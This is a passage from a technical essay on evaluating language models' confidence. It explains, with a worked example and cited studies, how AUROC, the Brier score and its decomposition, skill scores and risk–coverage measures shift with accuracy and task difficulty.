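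The small model in the example with 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks fails 10, 50 and 90 of them. Deleting nine in ten of the failures in each group leaves 1, 5 and 9. Accuracy rises from 50% to 91%, but AUROC stays at 0.856. Grimbly ran a similar check on real data. Models' confidence ranked answers much better in English (AUROC 0.82) than in the African languages (0.60), and accuracy was twice as high in English. Discarding correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched left the gap in AUROC almost unchanged.

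Researchers call AUROC independent of accuracy in this sense. But training a better model turns failures into successes on particular tasks rather than removing failures at random, so it changes both distributions.

### The example with three difficulty groups

Both models in the example are perfectly calibrated and rank the three difficulty groups correctly, but their AUROCs differ:

| | Small model | Large model |
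|---|---|---|
| Successes (easy, medium, hard) | 90, 50, 10 | 98, 90, 70 |
| Failures (easy, medium, hard) | 10, 50, 90 | 2, 10, 30 |
| Success–failure pairs | 22,500 | 10,836 |
| Success has higher confidence | 17,100 | 6,620 |
| Tied | 4,300 | 3,196 |
| Failure has higher confidence | 1,100 | 1,020 |
| AUROC | 0.856 | 0.758 |

With the small model, for example, each of the 90 easy successes has higher confidence than all 140 medium and hard failures, and each of the 50 medium successes has higher confidence than all 90 hard failures. That makes 12,600 + 4,500 = 17,100 pairs in which the success has the higher confidence.

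The large model's failures are slightly easier to spot than the small model's, because 71% of them are hard tasks, compared with 60%. If only the failures had changed, AUROC would have risen to 0.887. But hard tasks also make up 27% of the large model's successes, compared with 7% of the small model's. Low confidence is therefore a strong sign of failure for the small model but mostly accompanies success for the large one. A reader who took AUROC as a measure of self-knowledge would conclude that the large model had less of it, although both models have the same information about the difficulty groups.

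### The spread of difficulty

For a perfectly calibrated model, AUROC follows exactly from accuracy and the spread of its confidences. Take two tasks with chances of success *q* and *r*, where *q* is higher. The model solves only the first with probability *q*(1 − *r*) and only the second with probability *r*(1 − *q*). The difference between these is *q* − *r*, so the larger the gap in difficulty, the more often the ranking is right. Averaging over randomly drawn pairs of tasks gives

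AUROC = ½ + *D* / (4*a*(1 − *a*)),

where *a* is accuracy and *D* is the average difference in confidence between two tasks drawn at random. For the small model, *D* is 0.356 and 4*a*(1 − *a*) is 1. For the large model they are 0.124 and 0.482. Its higher accuracy makes the divisor smaller, but its confidences have moved much closer together, so AUROC falls.

Medical researchers know this effect well because they use AUROC, which they call the "c-statistic", to judge scores that predict illness. van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, simulated 100,000 people, gave each a risk, and drew outcomes with exactly those probabilities. AUROC was 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 0.93 when most were near one extreme or the other. Halving the evenly spread risks lowered AUROC to 0.72. *External validation of clinical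 prediction models using big datasets* (2016) cites the same pattern in real patients, from a study of heart disease in which AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages.

van Dalen concludes that one should judge such risk scores by their calibration instead. For self-assessment this goes too far, because a model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated too. The spread of a calibrated model's confidences depends both on how much the tasks differ and on how much of the difference the model detects. If the large model in the example couldn't tell medium tasks from hard ones, it would give both 80%, and its AUROC would drop from 0.758 to 0.666. That is a real loss of self-knowledge, and it lowers AUROC by about as much as the move from the small model to the large one, which involves no loss at all. *Assessing Discriminative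 Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (2016) makes the same point about medical scores: AUROC changes both with the mix of patients and with the validity of the score, so a single test of whether it has changed is misleading.

### Higher accuracy can also raise AUROC

AUROC can be biased against stronger models, as in the example, or in their favor. Grimbly found that AUROC rose with accuracy across models and languages, and that results for English and African languages lay close to one curve. Confidence was measured as the probability each model assigned to its chosen option.

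Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Suppose a model knows the answers to some four-option questions, guesses the rest, and always gives higher confidence to the answers it knows. If it knows 10%, it gets 32.5% right. Most of its correct answers are then lucky guesses, which its confidence can't separate from its wrong answers, so its AUROC is only 0.654. If it knows 80%, it gets 85% right and its AUROC is 0.971, even though it tells knowledge from guesswork perfectly in both cases. Grimbly's results fit this explanation, with AUROC falling from 0.82 to 0.54 on the hardest tenth of the English questions.

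Researchers have argued about the direction of the bias since at least 2019. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) took an image classifier with 95.3% accuracy and changed its 300 least confident correct answers to wrong ones, leaving all confidence scores the same. Accuracy fell to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. They concluded that AUROC comparisons are fair only between methods that assign confidence to the same model's predictions.

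Galil and colleagues object that a real classifier's confidence would change along with its answer. They also argue that the altered classifier's higher score is justified, because its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better. Across their 523 classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only 0.03.

AUROC correctly describes the altered classifier. But if the example is reversed, a classifier learns to solve 300 borderline cases, keeps all its confidences the same, and loses 0.044 of AUROC even though only its ability has changed. The correlation of 0.03 is less reassuring than it looks, because it averages over families of classifiers with opposite trends. Within one family of vision transformers the correlation was 0.84, and within another it was −0.68. A study that follows a single family of language models as they grow could find either trend.

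### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Combining tasks of very different difficulty can give a high AUROC to a predictor that uses only the difficulty of each task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two real programming tasks. An AI agent succeeded in nine of ten attempts at the first task and one of ten at the second. A predictor that assigns each task its overall success rate has an AUROC of 0.900 across the 20 attempts. On either task alone its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every attempt the same number.

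*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) expresses this as a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = *λ* × AUROC within groups + (1 − *λ*) × AUROC between groups,

where *λ* is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same group. When the groups are repeated attempts at single tasks, *λ* is tiny. Over 99.93% of the pairs in the agent records that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied came from different tasks or different agents. A predictor that knew only how hard each task was for each agent reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a similar gap for a confidence measure taken from models' internal scores. AUROC was 0.583 between attempts at the same question and 0.801 between attempts at different ones, and the pooled figure was 0.799.

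In-advance confidence usually can't get an AUROC above 0.5 within a single task, because the model sees the same prompt each time. A high AUROC for in-advance confidence therefore reflects knowledge of which tasks are hard, and it depends on how many easy and hard tasks the researcher included.

Combining datasets of different difficulty can also raise AUROC. If a model solves 90% of one dataset and 10% of another equally large one, and states 90% confidence on every task in the first and 10% on every task in the second, its AUROC is 0.5 on each dataset but 0.9 on the two combined. If it stated 90% on both, the combined AUROC would be 0.5, and correcting its confidence separately on each dataset would raise that to 0.9. The rule that rescaling can't change AUROC holds only when the same rescaling applies to every task. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External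 Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) avoids the problem by computing AUROC separately on each of four sets of questions and averaging the results.

### Ties and small numbers of failures

A coarse confidence scale creates ties, but these often have little effect on AUROC. When van Dalen rounded simulated risks to the nearest 10%, AUROC barely changed. But those risks ranged from 0 to 100%, while a strong model's confidences may all lie near the top. Suppose we rounded both models' confidences in the example to the nearest 25%. The small model's would become 100%, 50% and 0%, and its AUROC would stay at 0.856. The large model's would become 100% for both easy and medium tasks and 75% for hard ones, and its AUROC would fall from 0.758 to 0.721.

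Measured discrimination also depends on how a study counts ties. Psychologists have long used a statistic called gamma, which leaves tied pairs out. Gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when there are no ties, but the two can differ a lot when there are. Among the untied pairs in the example, the success has the higher confidence 94% of the time for the small model and 87% for the large one.

Strong models also have few failures, which makes their AUROC less certain. The DeLong method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval, finds the share of failures that each success outranks and the share of successes that outrank each failure. It divides the variance of the first set of shares by the number of successes and the variance of the second by the number of failures, then adds the two to get the variance of the AUROC. The 95% interval is 0.856 ± 0.040 for the small model and 0.758 ± 0.064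 for the large one. Both models attempted the same number of tasks, but the large model failed only 42, and the term for failures makes up about three quarters of its AUROC's variance.

At 99% accuracy, a model would fail three of 300 tasks, and AUROC would depend almost entirely on where those three ranked by confidence. With no failures, AUROC is undefined. Grimbly had to leave an easy science test out of some comparisons because the models made too few errors on it in English. Adding harder tasks would produce more failures, but it would also change the mix of difficulty, and therefore AUROC.

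### Should a score adjust for the tasks a user meets?

One could reply that the score should reflect the shift in difficulty, so none of this is a flaw. A person who uses the large model on those 300 tasks really will find its failures harder to pick out, and an AUROC of 0.758 is an accurate measure of that.

The reply is sound when the question is how well confidence works for one model on a known set of tasks, because knowing which tasks are hard is useful even if the model can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed agents' records under a fixed computing budget and found that allocating the budget by task difficulty worked better than only stopping attempts that seemed to be failing. Stopping attempts early was worthwhile only when AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but early warning systems scored only 0.50 to 0.55.

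Even for a user, though, AUROC doesn't measure how many errors would remain if someone took over the hard tasks. If someone took over the 100 hard tasks from the large model, it would make 12 errors on the other 200, while the small model would make 60 despite its higher AUROC. AUROC also doesn't test the threshold a user has to choose. Opitz compared eleven systems that check whether generated text is faithful to its source. The system with the third-highest average AUROC was the most accurate once Opitz set each system's threshold using other datasets.

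Despite this reply, we still can't infer a change in self-knowledge from a change in AUROC. The figures of 0.856 and 0.758 describe two models in use, but they differ only because the models can solve different tasks. We would need separate tests to find out whether a real model's ranking reflects anything beyond general difficulty.

### When malformed answers look like doubt

Weak models can also fail in ways that are easy to spot, which raises their AUROC without any self-assessment. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and generally found better discrimination in larger ones. The trend partly reversed for one measure, in which a second language model scored how confident each response sounded, based on hedging words such as "probably" and "might".

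On this measure, Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.763 and the far larger Qwen3-32B had 0.705, although their accuracies were 25% and 70% respectively. With the confidence the models stated as a number, Qwen3-32B had the higher AUROC, at 0.689 compared with 0.526 for Qwen3-0.6B.

When Tao and colleagues inspected the responses, they found that small models often ignored the instructions or gave no sign of how sure they were. The second model tended to score these responses as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong. It was detecting bad formatting, which can raise AUROC even when the scores reflect no real doubt. If 53% of a model's wrong responses received the lowest confidence score for being malformed, and the remaining scores were random, AUROC would be about 0.76.

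Tao and colleagues removed malformed responses, from which they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. This removed an average of 17% of responses per model, and as many as 5,000 of about 12,000 for Qwen3-0.6B, so the smallest and largest models were no longer compared on the same set of questions.

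## The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score depends on both calibration, meaning whether a model's stated probabilities are too high or too low, and discrimination, meaning how well they separate easy tasks from hard ones. ECE measures only the first and AUROC only the second. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, which can outweigh the other two when the models in a comparison differ a lot in ability.

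The score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = ((*p*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²) / *n*

If a model states an 80% chance of solving a task, it adds 0.04 to the sum if it succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. A perfect score is zero, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. The original version adds up the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one. Some papers still use it, including *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), so Brier scores from different papers may not be on the same scale.

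### Why honest probabilities minimise it

Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by "hedging", or stating something other than what they believed. Suppose a model's true chance of solving a task is *q* and it states *p*. The squared difference is (1 − *p*)² with probability *q*, and *p*² with probability 1 − *q*. Its expected value is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

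Only the first term depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if only the honest probability gives the best expected score. On a task with a 70% chance of success, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

Other plausible scores fail this test. With the absolute difference instead of the square, stating 70% on the same task gives an expected score of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that such a score always favors moving a forecast to 0 or 100%. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also penalizes a model that knows which tasks are easy but states its average accuracy on all of them.

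Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that an error of 10 percentage points in an estimate adds only 0.01 to the expected score. But if the true chance rises from 10% to 20%, a perfect forecaster's expected score gets worse by 0.07. The choice of tasks can therefore affect the score more than the quality of the estimates.

### Splitting the score

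In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these influences. Put all tasks with the same stated confidence in one group. Let *P* be the group's confidence, *s* the share of its tasks that the model solves, and *w* the group's share of all tasks. By the same algebra as above, the mean squared difference within a group is (*P* − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*). Averaged over groups, this gives

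Brier score = Σ *w*(*P* − *s*)² + Σ *w* *s*(1 − *s*).

The second sum is the variance of outcomes within groups. The variance of all outcomes together is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is accuracy, and it equals the variance within groups plus the variance between them. The second sum is therefore *a*(1 − *a*) − Σ *w*(*s* − *a*)², a step that *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) sets out in more general form. Substituting it gives Murphy's decomposition:

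Brier score = Σ *w*(*P* − *s*)² − Σ *w*(*s* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The three parts are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty:

- **Reliability** measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better. It uses the same gaps between confidence and accuracy as ECE, but squares them.
- **Resolution** measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the average. It is zero if tasks with high confidence succeed no more or less often than tasks with low confidence.
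- **Uncertainty** is the Brier score of a model that always states its overall accuracy.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same parts by comparing three forecasts: the original one, a recalibrated one that replaces each confidence with its group's success rate, and a constant one equal to overall accuracy. Reliability is how much the recalibrated forecast improves on the original, and resolution is how much it improves on the constant one. A model with poor reliability but good resolution therefore has useful information that a simple correction could bring out.

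Resolution is similar to discrimination, but it ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time. Resolution is then at its maximum, because the forecasts separate the outcomes perfectly, but AUROC is 0 and the Brier score is 1, the worst possible.

The split also depends on the grouping. If every task has a different confidence, each group holds one task, so its success rate is 0 or 100%. Resolution then reaches its maximum even if the confidences are random numbers. Researchers usually avoid this by using bins, as they do for ECE. But Siegert explains that the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because confidences vary within a bin.

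### The part that depends only on accuracy

Uncertainty, *a*(1 − *a*), is highest at 50% accuracy, at 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at 10% and 90%, and to about 0.01 at 1% and 99%. The table shows the effect on the imaginary model that states 90% confidence on every task.

| Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.410 |
| 70% | 0.040 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
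| 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 99% | 0.008 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.018 |

The Brier score falls by 0.008 for every percentage point of accuracy gained. Unlike ECE, it keeps improving after accuracy passes 90%, where the model becomes underconfident. Resolution is zero throughout.

A model that nearly always fails can score well too. Suppose a model solves 2% of its tasks and states 10% confidence on all of them. Its confidence is five times its success rate and doesn't help identify the tasks it will solve, but its Brier score is only 0.026. This problem affects some of the Brier scores that Kadavath and colleagues reported on code and mathematics. Across a family of models on a very hard benchmark, Brier scores could even worsen steadily as accuracy rose from 2% toward 50%, then improve, with no change in the quality of the models' self-assessment.

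Hoessly gives a medical example using simulated outcomes for two conditions. About 7% of people in the data had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. A model that overstated everyone's risk of osteoporosis by 10 percentage points had a median Brier score of 0.064. A model that knew each person's exact probability of smoking scored 0.168.

Statisticians advise comparing Brier scores only on the same data. Gneiting and Raftery write that scores are directly comparable if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Two weather forecasters meet this condition when they forecast rain for the same days, because the outcome is the same for both. But when two language models attempt the same tasks, each one forecasts its own success, and one may succeed where the other fails. So giving every model the same benchmark doesn't make their Brier scores comparable as measures of self-assessment.

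### Two calibrated models with different scores

The small and large models in the example with 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks are both perfectly calibrated, so their reliability terms are zero. Their scores are:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 86% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.107 | 0.014 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.120 |
| Brier score | 0.143 | 0.107 |
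| Brier skill score | 0.43 | 0.12 |

For the small model, the groups' success rates of 90%, 50% and 10% differ from its accuracy by 40, 0 and 40 points, so resolution is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.107. The large model's success rates differ from its accuracy by only 12, 4 and 16 points. Uncertainty is 0.130 lower for the large model than for the small one, and resolution is 0.093 lower, so the Brier score improves by the difference, 0.037.

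That improvement comes entirely from higher accuracy. If the large model stated 86% on every task regardless of difficulty, its Brier score would be 0.120, still better than the small model's 0.143.

Both models have an ECE of zero, so a user can take either one's stated probabilities at face value. The large model has the lower Brier score because its confidence is closer to the outcome on a typical task, which matters to someone who wants forecasts with the smallest squared error. The skill score, defined below, measures how much the confidences add for a user who already knows each model's overall accuracy. They add less for the large model because it succeeds on most tasks whatever their difficulty. These differences in score don't show that either model is better at recognizing difficulty, since both identify the three groups perfectly.

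Measures also disagree in real data. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, estimated the probability that factual statements were true by comparing the likelihood a language model assigned to each statement under a "factual" prompt and a "non-factual" one. In Hindi, ECE was 0.060, AUROC 0.58 and the Brier score 0.248. In English, ECE was worse, at 0.158, but AUROC and the Brier score were better, at 0.78 and 0.231. The statements were translations of each other, so the share of true ones was the same and uncertainty can't explain the difference in Brier scores. The Hindi probabilities were better calibrated, but their Brier score was barely better than that of a constant 50% prediction.

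### What the skill score fixes

The Brier skill score is the share by which a model's Brier score improves on always stating its overall accuracy:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (*a*(1 − *a*)) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for a model that does no better than the constant forecast, and negative for a model that does worse. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) accordingly calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term. For a perfectly calibrated model, the skill score also equals mean confidence on successes minus mean confidence on failures. The small model's confidence averages 71% on the tasks it solves and 29% on those it fails, while the large model's averages 88% and 76%.

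Dividing by uncertainty removes the advantage of a very high or very low success rate. In Hoessly's medical example, the biased osteoporosis model has a skill score of only about 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the perfect smoking model. The model that solves 2% of its tasks and always states 10% has a good Brier score but a skill score of −0.33, which reflects its poor self-assessment.

### What it leaves unsolved

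The skill score can still rise with accuracy alone. For the model that always states 90% confidence, it is −0.64 at 50% accuracy, −0.19 at 70% and zero at 90%. As with ECE, the score improves because accuracy gets closer to a fixed confidence. Resolution divided by uncertainty stays at zero, so it helps to report this ratio separately.

The ratio still depends on the spread of difficulty. Hoessly compared two simulated populations in which half of outcomes were positive. In the first, individual chances were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the forecasts contained random errors of up to 20 percentage points. In the second, the chances clustered around 50% and the forecasts were perfect. The median Brier scores were 0.179 and 0.200, which correspond to skill scores of about 0.28 and 0.20. The flawed forecasts scored better on both measures because the first population's outcomes were easier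 to predict. The drop in the running example, from 0.43 to 0.12, happens for the same reason.

Pooling has a similar effect. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that combining weather forecasts from places with different climates can overstate their skill. The language model in the earlier pooling example, whose stated confidence matches its accuracy at 90% on one dataset and 10% on the other, has a skill score of zero on each dataset but 0.64 on the two combined.

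Whether the model deserves credit for this depends on what its user already knows. Siegert argues that the reference should be the forecast people would use if the real one were unavailable, and that the overall frequency is often too weak a reference. In a test on European summer temperatures, using a related score, replacing the long-run average with a forecast based on the previous year lowered resolution from 0.079 to 0.043. For a language model, the reference could be its success rate on each dataset or at each level of difficulty. If it were the success rate at each level of difficulty, both models in the running example would have a skill score of zero, because their confidence adds no information beyond the difficulty group.

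The skill score also becomes unstable when a model succeeds or fails almost every time, because it divides by a number close to zero. A model with a true accuracy of 99% that states 95% confidence on each of 300 tasks should fail about three, which gives a skill score of −0.16. With one failure the score would be −0.66, with six it would be −0.05, and with none it is undefined. The chance of at most one failure is about one in five, so two tests of the same model could easily give very different results.

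*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) reports a case where rescaling the Brier score reversed a comparison between statistical methods. The reversal occurred with very small samples and rare outcomes, and the authors advise interpreting it cautiously.

The skill score is not strictly proper when the overall success rate comes from the same tasks as the score, although Murphy showed that the possible gain from dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of tasks grows. Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that a proper score that averages over individual forecasts can't give the same expected result to every constant forecast. Constant forecasts are all equally useless for finding the tasks a model will solve, but such a score still rates some of them better than others, so it can't measure discrimination alone. At 50% accuracy, for example, always stating 90% gives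 a Brier score of 0.41, while always stating 50% gives 0.25.

### The logarithmic score

The best-known alternative is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual outcome. It is also strictly proper, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score splits into the same three kinds of parts. The logarithmic score's uncertainty term, −*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *a*), also peaks at 50% accuracy and shrinks toward 0% and 100%, so switching to this score doesn't remove the influence of accuracy.

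The main practical difference between the logarithmic score and the Brier score is how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a failure is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, while the Brier penalty is close to 1 in both cases. At 100% confidence, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Language models often state 100%, so researchers who use the logarithmic score have to cap the stated values, and the result can depend heavily on the cap.

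### Calibration and discrimination in new scientific fields

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) shows what the decomposition can reveal when the base rate stays fixed. Models read a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. They also saw up to 16 results from related experiments, and estimated the probability that a hidden experiment supported the hypothesis.

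The hypotheses came from three domains: the effects of drugs on cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Each domain had 32,000 hypotheses for training and 2,000 for testing. Half the hypotheses in each domain were true, so uncertainty was 0.25 for every model. The table gives averages over the three domains.

| Model | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC |
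|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-30B, without extra training | 0.334 | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.661 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.043 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.079 | 0.050 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on all three domains | 0.177 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.820 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but its Brier score was worse than that of a constant 50%. The decomposition shows that poor calibration raised the score more than resolution lowered it. Recalibrating its probabilities in each domain would have lowered the score to about 0.20. The trained model in the last row, which gives its probability through an added numerical output instead of in words, improved on both calibration and resolution.

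Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of this model on two domains and tested each on the third. They measured how much of the improvement from full training remained in the domain left out.

| Domain left out | Brier score without training | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Reliability gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
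| Genes that cancer cells need | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic links to traits | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

Most of the gain in calibration carried over to the new domain, but almost none of the gain in discrimination did. For genetic links, resolution was slightly lower than without training. The models had mostly learned to state more suitable probabilities, though the Brier score alone would have made it look as if they had partly learned to judge evidence in an unfamiliar field. In two of the three domains, they still scored worse than always answering 50%.

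The calibration result may be due largely to the experiment's design. Every domain had the same share of true hypotheses, so a model that learned to keep its average probability near 50% would be better calibrated in all of them. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the transfer. A harder test would be to train on domains where half the hypotheses are true and evaluate on one where only a tenth are.

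The study concerns the truth of hypotheses, not the models' own success, so it doesn't show whether self-assessment carries over to new kinds of tasks. Its fixed base rate is also hard to reproduce for self-assessment. Researchers can choose hypotheses so that half are true whichever model they test, but if one model solves half of a set of tasks, a stronger model may solve nearly all of them.

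## Error rates when a model may decline tasks

Selective prediction measures how often a model fails when it may decline the tasks it is least confident about. A user can act directly on the resulting error rate, but a low rate can come from skill at the tasks as well as from skill at choosing which ones to decline.

### The risk–coverage curve

To draw the curve, one sorts the tasks from highest to lowest confidence and records the error rate on the top task, then on the top two, and so on until all the tasks are included. The share of tasks included is the coverage, and the error rate among them is the selective risk. The curve plots selective risk against coverage, so its height at full coverage is the model's ordinary error rate. The error rate drops as coverage shrinks if confidence helps predict failure; otherwise the curve is roughly flat. Galil and colleagues show the curve for a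 small image classifier that mislabels about 5% of all its test pictures but only about 0.5% of the 80% it is most confident about.

In the example with 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks, each model states only three confidence levels, so a threshold can keep one, two or three groups:

| Tasks kept | Coverage | Small model's error rate | Large model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 10% | 2% |
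| Easy and medium | 67% | 30% | 6% |
| All | 100% | 50% | 14% |

Dropping the hard third of tasks cuts the small model's error rate by 20 percentage points and the large model's by only 8. But the large model's error rate falls by a larger proportion, 57% compared with 40%. A study could therefore report that either model benefits more from declining tasks, depending on which measure it uses, although both models have the same information about difficulty.

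One can also fix the error rate and compare coverage. With a limit of 10%, the small model can keep the easy third and the large model can keep two thirds. With a limit of 15%, the large model can keep everything, which requires no self-assessment. The more accurate model has higher coverage under either limit, so coverage doesn't correct for the difference in overall accuracy in this example, although Galil and colleagues argue that coverage at a required accuracy, like AUROC, can effectively do so.

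Coverage at a strict error limit can reveal a weakness that overall accuracy does not. Galil and colleagues compared two image classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet was more accurate over the full test set, but it made so many confident mistakes that no confidence threshold raised its accuracy above 95%. ViT exceeded 95% whenever it classified fewer than half the images.

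### The area under the curve

Researchers often summarize the risk–coverage curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower is better. If confidence contains no information about which answers are correct, the expected error rate is the same at every level of coverage, and AURC equals the overall error rate. For the model that always states 90% confidence, AURC therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.10 as accuracy rises from 50% to 90%.

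In the example, AURC is 0.245 for the small model and 0.057 for the large one, if tasks with equal confidence are ranked in random order. If the large model stated 86% confidence on every task, its AURC would be 0.14, still far better than the small model's. A model that can't tell easy tasks from hard ones can therefore have a better AURC than a model that can.

Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two models that predict stock prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it states 60% when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. An investor could use B to act only on correct predictions, whereas A gives no warning of its mistakes. Yet A's AURC is 0.05 and B's is about 0.23. (The paper gives 0.12 for B, apparently a slip, but A comes out ahead either way.)

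Excess AURC, or E-AURC, is an attempt to remove the effect of accuracy. It subtracts the lowest AURC that a model with the same accuracy could achieve. That minimum occurs when every success has higher confidence than every failure. Selective risk is then zero until coverage reaches the accuracy *a*, and at any higher coverage *c* it is 1 − *a*/*c*. The area is

lowest possible AURC = (1 − *a*) + *a* ln *a*,

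where ln is the natural logarithm. Model B reaches this minimum, so its E-AURC is zero, the best possible value.

E-AURC is zero for any model that ranks its answers perfectly, but it varies with accuracy among models whose rankings are useless. Galil and colleagues give an example with two models that each state the same confidence on every task, so neither can discriminate at all. One has 20% accuracy and the other 80%. Their AURCs are 0.80 and 0.20, and the lowest possible values at those accuracies are about 0.48 and 0.02. E-AURC is the difference, about 0.32 for the weaker model and 0.18 for the stronger one.

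More generally, when confidence contains no information, E-AURC is −*a* ln *a*, where *a* is accuracy. This is highest at about 37% accuracy and falls to 0.01 at 99%. If a family of models became more accurate but its confidence remained uninformative, its E-AURC would first get worse and then steadily improve. On a benchmark where most of the models score above 40%, the results would mainly show the improvement.

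The two calibrated models in the running example also differ:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.245 | 0.057 |
| Lowest possible AURC | 0.153 | 0.010 |
| E-AURC | 0.092 | 0.046 |

By E-AURC, the large model's ranking is twice as good. By AUROC, it is worse, at 0.758 compared with 0.856.

### The weight of confident failures

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to AURC, that a few failures near the top of the confidence ranking can dominate it. A failure on the highest-confidence task raises selective risk at every coverage, and raises it most when the model keeps few tasks. Selective risk is then 100% when the model keeps one task, at least 50% when it keeps two and at least 33% when it keeps three.

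If there are *N* tasks, a failure in position *t* adds

(1 / *N*) × (1/*t* + 1/(*t* + 1) + … + 1/*N*)

to AURC. With 100 tasks, a failure in first place adds 0.052, one in 50th place adds 0.007, and one in last place adds 0.0001. The first therefore counts about seven times as much as the one in the middle.

A few confident failures can reverse a comparison based on AURC. Traub and colleagues compared two image classifiers, which used different confidence measures, on a standard set of small pictures. One was more accurate and ranked its answers better, but AURC favored the other. A handful of confident failures, out of 446 failures, explained most of the result. Many of the pictures responsible were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the answers counted as failures may have been correct.

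The same problem could affect comparisons of language models by scale. As a model improves, errors in the answer key make up a larger share of its recorded failures. A strong model is likely to be confident on those questions, so AURC heavily penalizes correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), which divides the number of failures kept by the number of *all* tasks instead of the number kept. A failure in first place then adds only about twice as much as one in the middle. AUGRC is the average share of all tasks that end in an undetected failure, taken over every level of coverage. It has a simple relationship to accuracy and AUROC:

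AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

The second term is the lowest possible AUGRC at that accuracy, and the first is how much imperfect ranking adds to it. Raising either accuracy or AUROC with the other fixed always improves the score. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC in a comparison of 13 confidence measures, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

In the example, AUGRC is 0.161 for the small model and 0.039 for the large one, so the large model scores better on this measure too. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to reward both making fewer mistakes and flagging more of them, since either reduces undetected failures. That makes it a sensible way to choose a system, but it can't show whether a larger model is better at judging itself.

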